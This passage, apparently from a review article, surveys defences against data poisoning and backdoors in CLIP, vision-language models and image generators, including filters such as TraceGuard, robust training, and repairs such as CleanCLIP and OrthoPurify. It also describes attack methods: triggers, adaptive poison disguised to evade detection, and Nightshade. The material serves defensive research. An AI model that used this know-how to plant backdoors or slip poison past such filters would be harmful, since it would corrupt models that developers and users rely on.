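Huang and colleagues removed the 10 percent of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained new ResNet-50 models on the rest. The success rates of the patch backdoor and the attack on one photograph fell from 100 percent to zero, and that of the clean-label attack fell from 95 percent to zero. A trigger that used a photo filter still worked 9.6 percent of the time, down from 78.7 percent, and the attack with three triggers and different targets still worked 15 percent of the time, down from 74.7 percent. With SafeCLIP, a training method meant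 to resist poison, the attack on one photograph still worked 100 percent of the time.

The new models were about as accurate on ordinary pictures as the old ones. With the patch backdoor, for example, ImageNet accuracy fell from 17.0 to 16.2 percent. The researchers think removal did little harm because many outliers were useless, such as the notices that a picture was no longer available. The same search also found the repeated birthday cakes. For the patch alone, removing 1 percent of the data was enough to stop the attack.

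They also tested an attacker who controlled the training and penalised high SLOF scores for the poison, and the detector still found the poison. This is reassuring, but a more relevant attacker would control only the data and design the poison to be less isolated.

In a later comparison by Li and colleagues, the same detector did much worse, catching an average of only 7.4 percent of the poison across 19 attacks. Some of those attacks target VLMs, which the detector was not built for. But it also caught only 4.8 percent of the poison in the patch backdoor while flagging 4.95 percent of clean pairs, which is no better than chance. The choice of embedding model may be one reason. A CLIP model that has learned the backdoor puts patched pictures in a separate group, which a model that was not trained on the poison would not be expected to do.

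### What poison has to do to work

Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can often disguise what a detector measures, such as a low alignment score, without weakening the attack. They therefore built TraceGuard around something the attacker can't remove. To change a model despite a much larger number of clean pairs, a small number of poison pairs must all push it in the same direction. Shan and colleagues used a similar idea to explain why their poison could overcome a larger number of varied clean pairs.

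To make the argument precise, let J measure how strongly the model shows the behaviour the attacker wants. The attack succeeds if poisoning raises J by at least κ. To a first approximation, the increase is

$$\Delta J=R+\epsilon\sum_{z}I(z)$$

where ε is the share of poison in the data. Each z is a pattern that several poison pairs have in common, such as a trigger or a false association, and I(z) is the influence of the pairs that carry it. R covers everything the approximation leaves out. If R is too small to make the attack succeed by itself, then a successful attack with m shared patterns must contain at least one for which

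$$I(z)\ge\frac{\kappa-|R|}{\epsilon\,m}$$

If the attacker halves the share of poison and everything else stays the same, this minimum influence doubles. The influence depends on how many of the poison pairs carry the pattern and on whether their training updates reinforce one another. For two pairs and one linear layer of the network, the researchers write the agreement between the updates as

$$\langle g_i,g_j\rangle=\langle h_i,h_j\rangle\,\langle\delta_i,\delta_j\rangle$$

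The first factor on the right measures how similarly the model represents the two pairs at that layer. The second measures whether training pushes the layer's output in the same direction for both. If an attacker makes the pairs too different from one another, their updates no longer reinforce each other and the attack weakens.

The argument convincingly shows that effective poison must have a collective influence on the model being trained, but not that a defender can see that influence before training. TraceGuard examines the data with public CLIP encoders, which may not represent the pairs in the way that matters to the model being trained. Li and colleagues therefore treat the visibility of this influence as a prediction to test.

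They tested it by weakening five attacks without changing the amount of poison. For example, they made versions of *Shadowcast*, the warning-light attack, that succeeded 10, 55 and 97 percent of the time. As the attacks became more effective, the poison generally moved further from the clean data on TraceGuard's measurements, while alignment scores barely changed. At a 5 percent false positive rate, no alignment score caught more than 13 percent of the poison in the most effective versions.

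### Six measurements of a pair

TraceGuard compares each pair with its ten nearest neighbours. Like LEMON, it checks whether pairs with similar pictures also have similar texts, and whether pairs with similar texts also have similar pictures. For the first check, with e(y) as the embedding of text y and N(i) as the pairs whose pictures are closest to picture i, the score is

$$S(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\langle e(y_i),e(y_j)\rangle$$

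The second check swaps the roles of pictures and texts, so there are two measurements. A low value is suspicious. For example, if a cat photograph has the caption "a dog asleep on a rug", the captions of similar photographs might have an average similarity of only 0.55 to that caption.

A third measurement compares this with how similar the pictures are. If the photograph has an average similarity of 0.85 to its neighbours, the gap is 0.30. TraceGuard computes the gap in both directions and keeps the larger one.

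The fourth looks at where a pair leads if one moves to a pair with a similar picture and then to one with a similar text, compared with making the same moves in the opposite order. If P_x and P_y contain the probabilities of moving to each neighbour by picture and by text, the difference for pair i is

$$D(i)=\lVert (P_xP_y)_i-(P_yP_x)_i\rVert$$

For an accurately captioned picture of a dog, starting from either the picture or the caption usually leads to other dogs. A *Shadowcast* pair might combine a true caption about a low-fuel light with a picture that the encoder represents like a check-engine light. Starting from the picture then leads toward check-engine lights, while starting from the caption leads toward low-fuel lights. This measurement alone caught 90 percent of the *Shadowcast* poison at a 5 percent false positive rate.

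The last two concern short phrases in the text. One finds the phrase that occurs most often in the rest of the dataset and records how common it is. The other deletes each phrase in turn and records the largest improvement in the match with the neighbours' texts:

$$E(i)=\max_z\big[S^{-z}(i)-S(i)\big]_+$$

S^{-z} is the score after deleting phrase z, and the plus sign means that decreases count as zero. If deleting "dog" raises the cat photograph's score from 0.55 to 0.70, the gain is 0.15.

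No single measurement worked for every attack. Phrase frequency detected all the poison in one backdoor attack whose trigger included ordinary words, but only 2 percent of the *Shadowcast* poison. Harmless captions also repeat phrases, and accidental mismatches can look odd beside their neighbours. TraceGuard therefore has to combine the measurements.

### Agreement between rankings

TraceGuard uses the six measurements to rank the whole dataset in five ways, with the most suspicious pairs at the top. It then counts in how many rankings each pair falls in the top 10 percent. A random pair has an average count of 0.5, since it has a one in ten chance in each ranking.

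It chooses the ranking whose top pairs also tend to do well in the others. To decide how many pairs to select from it, TraceGuard tries fixed shares of the data from 1 to 70 percent. For each share p, it computes c, the difference between the average count inside the selection and outside it. It then picks the share with the highest value of

$$p\,(c-2)$$

provided that c is at least 1. Suppose the top 5 percent of pairs have an average count of 4.0. The overall average of 0.5 means that the rest average about 0.32, so c is 3.68 and the value is 0.084. If the top 10 percent have an average of 3.0, the value is only 0.078, so TraceGuard prefers the smaller selection.

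If many of the selected pairs share a phrase that is uncommon in the dataset, TraceGuard can replace the selection with every pair that contains the phrase. This adds poisoned pairs that ranked lower and drops odd pairs unrelated to the poison. If there is no suitable phrase, TraceGuard looks for a small group at the top of one of the measurements, followed by a sharp drop. It then removes the alternative group with the highest c, as long as c is at least 1. If no group qualifies, it uses the original selection.

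Much of the method's accuracy comes from these later steps. For MP-Nav, an attack that makes a VLM confuse one concept with another, they raised the share of poison caught from 5 to 100 percent, while the false positive rate fell from 20.1 to 4.4 percent.

### Nineteen attacks

TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4 percent of the poison and 5.4 percent of the clean data across the 19 attacks. It removed at least 90 percent of the poison in every attack. Li and colleagues then trained models on the remaining data, and in 13 cases the attack succeeded at most 1 percent of the time.

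The choice of pairs to remove mattered more than the number removed. After TraceGuard removed suspect pairs, the BadCLIP++ backdoor attack on CLIP succeeded 4.2 percent of the time, averaged over three training runs. When the same number of pairs was removed at random, the attack still succeeded 89 percent of the time.

Of the other six attacks, four succeeded between 1 and 10 percent of the time after filtering. They included BadCLIP++, at 3.2 percent in the main test, and CBV, a clean-label backdoor for VLMs whose success rate rose from 4.4 to 6.8 percent. The success rate of CorruptEncoder, an attack on image encoders, rose from 0.02 to 1.66 percent, but the attack had never worked in this setting, so its result is weak evidence about the defence.

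Filtering clearly failed to stop the remaining two attacks. TokenSwap, a backdoor that targets a VLM's understanding of how the parts of a scene fit together, still succeeded 39.2 percent of the time in the main test, though only 6.3 percent in a separate comparison. ToxicTextCLIP's success rate rose from 93.1 to 94.0 percent, even though the filter had caught most of its poison.

ToxicTextCLIP also shows that removing clean data can help an attacker. The attack's success rate was 79 percent when the researchers removed only the poison that TraceGuard had found, and 92 percent when they also removed the clean pairs it had wrongly flagged. This fits earlier experiments, in which clean pairs weakened the effect of poison. But each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance.

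Filtering sometimes made models worse at their normal task, lowering performance on clean tests by 18.8 points for *Shadowcast* and 14.2 for MP-Nav. Performance fell about as far when the researchers removed only poison, so clean pairs removed by mistake were not the main cause. In small fine-tuning sets, poison pairs with accurate text may also teach the model something useful.

### What TraceGuard misses

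Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard against attackers who knew how it worked and disguised their poison to evade it. The results partly support the idea that hiding poison weakens it. One disguise for BadCLIP++ reduced the share of poison caught from 100 to 1 percent, but the attack's success rate before any filtering also fell, from 87 to 8 percent.

Before filtering, a different backdoor was about as effective disguised as undisguised, and TraceGuard caught only 12.7 percent of its disguised poison. After filtering, the disguised version succeeded 16.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for the undisguised one. Effective poison may have to leave some collective trace, but these six measurements won't always reveal it.

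TraceGuard can also miss small amounts of poison. In tests that varied the share of BadCLIP++ poison, it found none at the four rates below 5 percent, even though it removed 10 percent of the data each time. Yet in the main test it caught all the BadCLIP++ poison, which made up only about 0.3 percent of the data, judging by the reported removal rates. Its success evidently depends on the rest of the dataset as well as on the attack.

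How much poison the method catches also depends on the encoder. Replacing the standard version of CLIP with another reduced the share of BadCLIP++ poison caught from 100 to 1 percent. For *Shadowcast*, one older version caught 2 percent, while SigLIP caught everything. A defender who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to choose an encoder.

TraceGuard removes only one group of pairs, so the presence of one attack can cause it to miss another. In a dataset with four attacks, it caught at least 90 percent of the poison from three of them but almost none from BadCLIP++. In a dataset with only BadCLIP++ and the patch backdoor, it caught all of the BadCLIP++ poison but less than 5 percent of the patched pairs.

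TraceGuard removes data even when there is no poison. It discarded 5 to 10 percent of the pairs in clean datasets from a single source and 20 percent of those in a clean mixture. In the mixture, it removed 41 percent of the pairs from Conceptual Captions but about 6 percent of those from the MS COCO validation set. Its rules always select something to remove, so a developer can't use it to decide whether a dataset is poisoned. Li and colleagues caution that removing a pair does not prove that its supplier meant harm.

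The largest test set, about 592,000 pairs, took three to four hours to process. If the time grew in proportion, a billion pairs would take seven to nine months on the same hardware. A developer could divide the data among more machines, but processing each part separately would break up the patterns that TraceGuard is designed to detect.

### No tests on image generators

None of these experiments trained a text-to-image model on the filtered data. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers, captioning models and CLIP, while Huang and colleagues trained only CLIP. The 19 attacks on TraceGuard covered CLIP, image search and VLMs.

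Neighbour methods would probably also detect crude poison in a generator's training data, unless there were enough false pairs to fill one another's neighbourhoods. Nightshade would be harder to detect because its changes mostly don't affect CLIP. The altered pictures of dogs would have ordinary pictures of dogs and captions about dogs as their neighbours. A detector that used the generator's image encoder might detect the altered pictures' resemblance to cats, but that encoder may be poor at grouping pictures by subject, so this would need testing.

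Comparing pairs could also help with recaptioned data. *Symbal* (2026) describes a way to find a captioning model's repeated mistakes by checking groups of pairs instead of single pairs. The method gathers all pictures whose captions make a particular claim, such as that a cat is present, and sorts them into groups of similar pictures. It then scores how badly each group fits the claim and uses a model to describe what the pictures in the worst-fitting group have in common.

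This approach could help against the attack that makes a captioner call statues cats. If the altered statues formed their own group, a reviewer could spot the error from one description instead of checking thousands of pairs. But if the encoder used for sorting made the same mistake as the captioner's encoder, the statues would be grouped with the real cats.

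## Training methods that limit what false pairs can teach

No filter catches every poison pair, so a developer may also want to change the training to make the model learn less from the pairs that remain. If a model has already learned a false association, the developer has to repair or replace it. Researchers designed nearly all of these methods for CLIP, and most of the repairs address only backdoors.

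### Giving each picture a different caption

A poison pair works when training repeatedly pulls its image toward its false caption. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduces RoCLIP, a method that regularly separates images from their captions. RoCLIP keeps a pool of recent captions, equal in size to 2 percent of the dataset, and continually replaces the oldest with new ones. On every third pass through the data, it pulls each image toward the closest caption in the pool instead of its own.

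Suppose an attacker has captioned a photograph of a deer as a truck. The caption in the pool closest to the photograph is more likely to mention a deer or a forest than a truck, so training on that caption doesn't reinforce the false association. This works early in training because the image and caption in a clean pair become similar quickly, helped by many related pairs, while those in a poison pair take longer. If the model had already learned the false association, the closest caption might well be about a truck.

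On the other passes, the program uses the original pairs. Throughout training it also randomly crops, recolours or blurs the images and replaces, swaps or deletes words in the captions.

Researchers tested the RoCLIP training method on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, with 50 false captions for each of 16 target photographs. Models gave the false label to 15 of the photographs after ordinary training and to two after training with RoCLIP. RoCLIP also reduced the success rate of a patch backdoor from 78 percent to zero. The researchers say that accuracy was similar when the model classified pictures by comparing them with captions, but on ImageNet it fell from 9.6 percent with ordinary training to 6.6 percent with RoCLIP. A classifier trained on the image embeddings did slightly better with RoCLIP, at 24.1 percent instead of 22.2.

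A smaller test with 100,000 pairs shows where such gains came from. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on the embeddings of tiny pictures in ten categories:

| Training | Attack on one photograph | Patch backdoor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% |
| Random changes only | 12.5% | 0.33% | 72.9% |
| Caption pool only | 0% | 0.67% | 60.1% |
| Both (RoCLIP) | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

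The random changes alone gave most of the protection and all of the extra accuracy. Adding the pool stopped the remaining attacks but lowered accuracy by almost 6 points.

### Training pictures and captions separately

The same team then developed SafeCLIP. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, found that with only 0.01 percent poison, a single pass of ordinary training made the poison pairs look just like clean ones. SafeCLIP therefore decides which pairs to trust before ordinary training begins:

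1. For five passes, it compares images only with images and texts only with texts. A cat photograph moves closer to other cats and a caption about a plane moves closer to other captions about planes, but nothing links the two.
2. It makes one pass with the usual CLIP loss at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. Large groups of matching pictures and captions start to line up, while false pairs stay far apart.
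3. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the pairs' similarity scores. A pair counts as safe if it has more than a 90 percent probability of belonging to the higher curve.
4. Only the safe pairs then get ordinary CLIP training. The images and texts of the risky pairs continue to train separately. After each pass, the program scores every pair again and enlarges the safe set by 1 percent of the data.

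In a dataset of a million pairs with 0.05 percent poison, the first safe set contained 11.4 percent of the data and had a poison rate of only 0.000375 percent. The gentle pass in step 2 has to be brief. In one test, 0.09 percent of the poison ended up in the safe set after one pass, but 6.8 percent did after two. Without the pass, 12.28 percent did, because the model hadn't yet learned which pictures and captions belonged together.

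On the full 3 million pairs, SafeCLIP cut the success rate of the attack on single photographs from 93.75 percent to zero, and the success rate of a patch backdoor from 100 percent to zero. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 19.4 to 18.2 percent. RoCLIP's accuracy was 5.8 percent, though it had trained for half as many passes. The test on single photographs used 16 targets, so the attack's true success rate against SafeCLIP could still be as high as about 17 percent.

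Huang and colleagues later found that the attack on one photograph still worked against SafeCLIP. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* reports that at a higher poison rate, 0.5 percent, SafeCLIP wrongly put more than 70 percent of the clean pairs in the risky set.

### Comparing words with parts of a picture

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP use one embedding for the whole picture, which can hide a small suspicious detail. Semantic Shield, which Ishmam and Thomas introduced in 2024, uses separate regions instead. A language model supplies facts about the things in a caption, such as a banana's shape and colour. Training then penalises CLIP for attending to regions that don't fit these facts. A checkerboard patch has nothing to do with bananas, so CLIP should learn less from it. The method would probably help less when a picture of a cat has a caption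 about a dog, because fur, ears and four legs fit both animals.

The 2025 method OTCCLIP keeps RoCLIP's changing pool but chooses each new caption by comparing patches of the image with individual words. Apart from a term that speeds up the calculation, the score for a caption is

$$M=\min_T\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\,(1-s_{uv})$$

Here s_uv is the similarity between patch u and word v, and T_uv is how much of the patch's weight the program assigns to the word. Every patch and every word must use up its full weight, so one strong match can't determine the score. The caption "a dog on a beach" gets a good (low) score only if some patches fit the dog and others fit the beach. OTCCLIP also adds a training loss that brings well-matched patches and words closer together.

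When 0.5 percent of a million training pairs were poisoned, the attack on single photographs succeeded 93.75 percent of the time without a defence, 56.25 percent with RoCLIP, 6.25 percent with SafeCLIP and never with OTCCLIP. On MS COCO, OTCCLIP reduced the success rate from 68.75 to 6.25 percent. ImageNet accuracy was 10.5 percent with OTCCLIP and 9.6 percent with ordinary training. This is weak evidence that OTCCLIP improves accuracy, because the accuracy figures for ordinary CLIP and RoCLIP are identical to those in the RoCLIP paper, whose models trained for fewer passes. OTCCLIP also takes more computation, which could matter for a dataset of billions of pairs.

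### Repairing a poisoned CLIP

Further training on clean pairs can fail to remove a backdoor that a model has already learned. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models trained on 3 million pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, which had learned to respond to a patch placed in the image. After the models were trained on 100,000 clean pairs, the patch still worked 99.8 percent of the time, because none of the clean pictures contained it.

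CleanCLIP adds a second loss to the usual one:

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{self}}$$

CleanCLIP's new term pulls the embedding of each image toward that of an altered copy, and does the same for each text. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts. To give an image and its altered copy similar embeddings, the encoder has to rely on the image's general content, which should make it less sensitive to a trigger. In a poisoned model, blending a faint trigger into an image moved its embedding by an average of 1.62, on a scale where 0 means no change and 4 means the opposite direction. CleanCLIP reduced this to 0.57, close to the 0.4 of a model trained without poisoned data.

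| Further training on clean pairs | Patch backdoor | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 19.1% |
| Usual loss only | 99.8% | 18.5% |
| New loss only | 0.9% | 13.1% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5% | 18.1% |

The new loss removes most of the backdoor but damages the model's links between pictures and words, which the usual loss preserves. CleanCLIP also worked fairly well on a much stronger model, OpenAI's CLIP. After the researchers planted a backdoor in that model, CleanCLIP reduced the backdoor's success rate from 94.6 to 17 percent, while the model's accuracy fell from 58.4 to 57 percent.

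The repair requires plenty of clean data. With 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch still worked 53 percent of the time. Training on poisoned data with the combined loss from the start was less effective than repairing the model later, and left the patch working 90.7 percent of the time.

Bansal and colleagues tested only backdoors. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman note that the researchers who devised the sheep and aeroplane attack had proposed repairing false associations that have no trigger by fine-tuning the model on a clean dataset about as large as the poisoned one. This is reasonable after a small fine-tuning run, but much less useful for a model that learned its error from billions of pairs, because anyone with that many clean pairs could train a new model.

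### Backdoors that survive CleanCLIP

Later attacks showed how much CleanCLIP's success depends on the trigger. BadCLIP uses a trigger designed to exploit CLIP's embeddings. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, found that the attack still worked 89.7 percent of the time after CleanCLIP, down from 99.8. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) reports that existing cleaning methods also failed against simple triggers, in this case patches and overlays with a regular structure. Its own repair method also works with synthetic image-text pairs, which would help a developer who can't find enough trustworthy web data.

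Zhang and colleagues' method, RVPT, leaves CLIP's weights alone and adds small trainable vectors to the later layers of the image encoder. These amount to 0.27 percent of the model's parameters. The defender trains them on a few labelled clean pictures with the loss

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{repel}}$$

The first term rewards correct labels. The second measures how similar the features are to those of the original poisoned encoder, so lowering the loss pushes them apart, and α sets how strongly. The encoder keeps features that help with labelling. A trigger doesn't help to label clean pictures, so nothing in the loss preserves the encoder's response to it. RVPT reduced BadCLIP's success rate to 2.8 percent, and ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, from 61.3 to 61.8 percent. But the repair adapts CLIP to the categories in the labelled pictures, which may not suit someone who wants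 to search for things outside those categories.

Defenders can also repair a model by adjusting its text prompts. *Neural Antidote* (2025) first approximates the trigger, then adjusts the prompt for each category so that pictures with the trigger no longer match the attacker's label. Across seven attacks, the average attack success rate after this repair was 0.39 percent, and accuracy was 58.86 percent.

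Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, start by working out which label the attacker chose. They design one disturbance that makes CLIP misclassify pictures in general, and look for the label whose share of the predictions rises most:

$$y_t=\arg\max_y\big(P_{\text{disturbed}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

In a clean model, the wrong answers should be spread over many labels. If "mushroom" rises from 0.1 to 40 percent of the answers, it is probably a backdoor's target. InverTune then searches for a small pattern that makes ordinary pictures match "mushroom", finds the neurons that react to that pattern, and retrains only those neurons. This reduced the BadCLIP attack's success rate from 98.36 to 0.49 percent. InverTune needed a tenth as much clean data as earlier methods, and the data didn't have to come from the poisoned dataset.

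Repairs that work by reconstructing an added pattern do little for a model that has learned to call every pistol a toy, because an ordinary photograph of a pistol causes the error without any added pattern. Correctly captioned pictures of pistols are a more promising remedy.

### Results from another team

Li and colleagues tested several of these defences against attacks that their developers hadn't all considered. Each cell gives the change in attack success followed by the change in normal performance, both in percentage points:

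| Attack | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Semantic Shield | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | −15 / −15 | +75 / −51 | −8 / +4 | 0 / 0 |
| False captions for chosen pictures | 0 / −13 | −13 / −77 | 0 / +2 | 0 / +1 |
| False matches in image search | −21 / −59 | −20 / −75 | +25 / 0 | −15 / −9 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | −93 / −18 | −5 / −55 | +1 / −7 | 0 / +11 |
| BadCLIP++ | −85 / −5 | −64 / −25 | −27 / −24 | −4 / −1 |

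These results are much worse than the original ones. RoCLIP stopped most of the last two attacks, but SafeCLIP made the patch backdoor more successful and badly damaged normal performance. CleanCLIP did little here, although it cut the success rate of another backdoor, C² Attack, by 92 points without hurting the model.

The test conditions partly explain the difference. Most of these models trained on about 100,000 pairs, and SafeCLIP's developers had already found that it let through more poison and classified less of the data as safe on datasets that small. The results for the first two attacks also change in steps of 12.5 or about 7.7 points, which suggests only 8 or 13 test cases. Li and colleagues were also promoting a rival defence. Still, the published settings may not work on a new dataset.

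### Vision-language models

Li and colleagues also tested RobustIT, which adds restrictions while a VLM learns to follow instructions. It reduced the success of *Shadowcast*, the warning-light attack, by 89.5 points, but also lowered normal performance by 13.7 points. Against another attack, VL-Trojan, it reduced attack success by 96.6 points but left the model almost useless, with normal performance down 92.4 points.

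*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces OrthoPurify, which edits a suspect model's weights once instead of retraining it. The method mainly targets vision-language models in which someone has fine-tuned only the small network that connects the image encoder to the language model. The defender needs that network's original weights and a few clean examples.

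Subtracting the original weights from the suspect ones gives ΔW, the total change from fine-tuning. The researchers found the strongest directions of this change and compared them with those from clean fine-tuning. In LLaVA-1.5, most of the directions nearly coincided, at angles below 30 degrees. But for all six backdoors tested, one direction was more than 70 degrees away from the clean ones. OrthoPurify collects such directions as the columns of a matrix D and removes them from the change:

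$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\Delta W\,DD^{\top}$$

Removing the suspicious direction (0, 1) from a row (3, 4) of the change leaves (3, 0). In the researchers' check, removing these directions reduced the attacks' success to zero.

OrthoPurify doesn't need a fully trained clean model for its comparison. After two training steps with eight clean examples each, it found almost the same suspicious directions. It kept at most 17 percent of the change's squared size along those directions, while clean fine-tuning and three pruning methods kept at least 93 percent.

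The poisoned models output a fixed phrase, "you have been hacked lol", when the input contained a trigger. A false name for an ordinary object might be harder to separate from normal learning, since the model learns true names in the same way. OrthoPurify also can't remove an error that the original weights already contain.

### Image generators

Defenders have fewer options with a text-to-image model than with CLIP, because CLIP defences rely on comparing embeddings, whereas a generator learns by removing noise from pictures. Ordinary training on clean pairs weakens the poison slowly. Nightshade's success rate was still 84 percent after training on 200,000 clean pairs.

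Returning to an earlier version of the model, as Ding and colleagues recommend, is more dependable because it undoes everything the model learned from the poison, including damage nobody has noticed. The developer needs a version saved before the poison arrived, and must clean the new data before training on it again. This takes little work after a small update to a large model, but it is impossible if the generator trained on the poison from the beginning, because no clean version exists.

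Concept-removal methods retrain a generator so that it stops drawing a named thing. They could help if "a photo of a cat" produces a hateful meme, because nobody needs the generator to draw the meme. They are a poor fit for a generator that draws cats when asked for dogs, because removing "cat" would spoil legitimate requests for cats without teaching the generator what a dog looks like.

Developers might also adapt SafeCLIP's treatment of risky pairs to generators. Many generators already train on some pictures without their captions, so a developer could drop the caption whenever a pair looks suspicious. The model would still learn from the picture without linking it to a false caption. Recaptioning instead replaces the caption with a new description, but neither method would do much against Nightshade.
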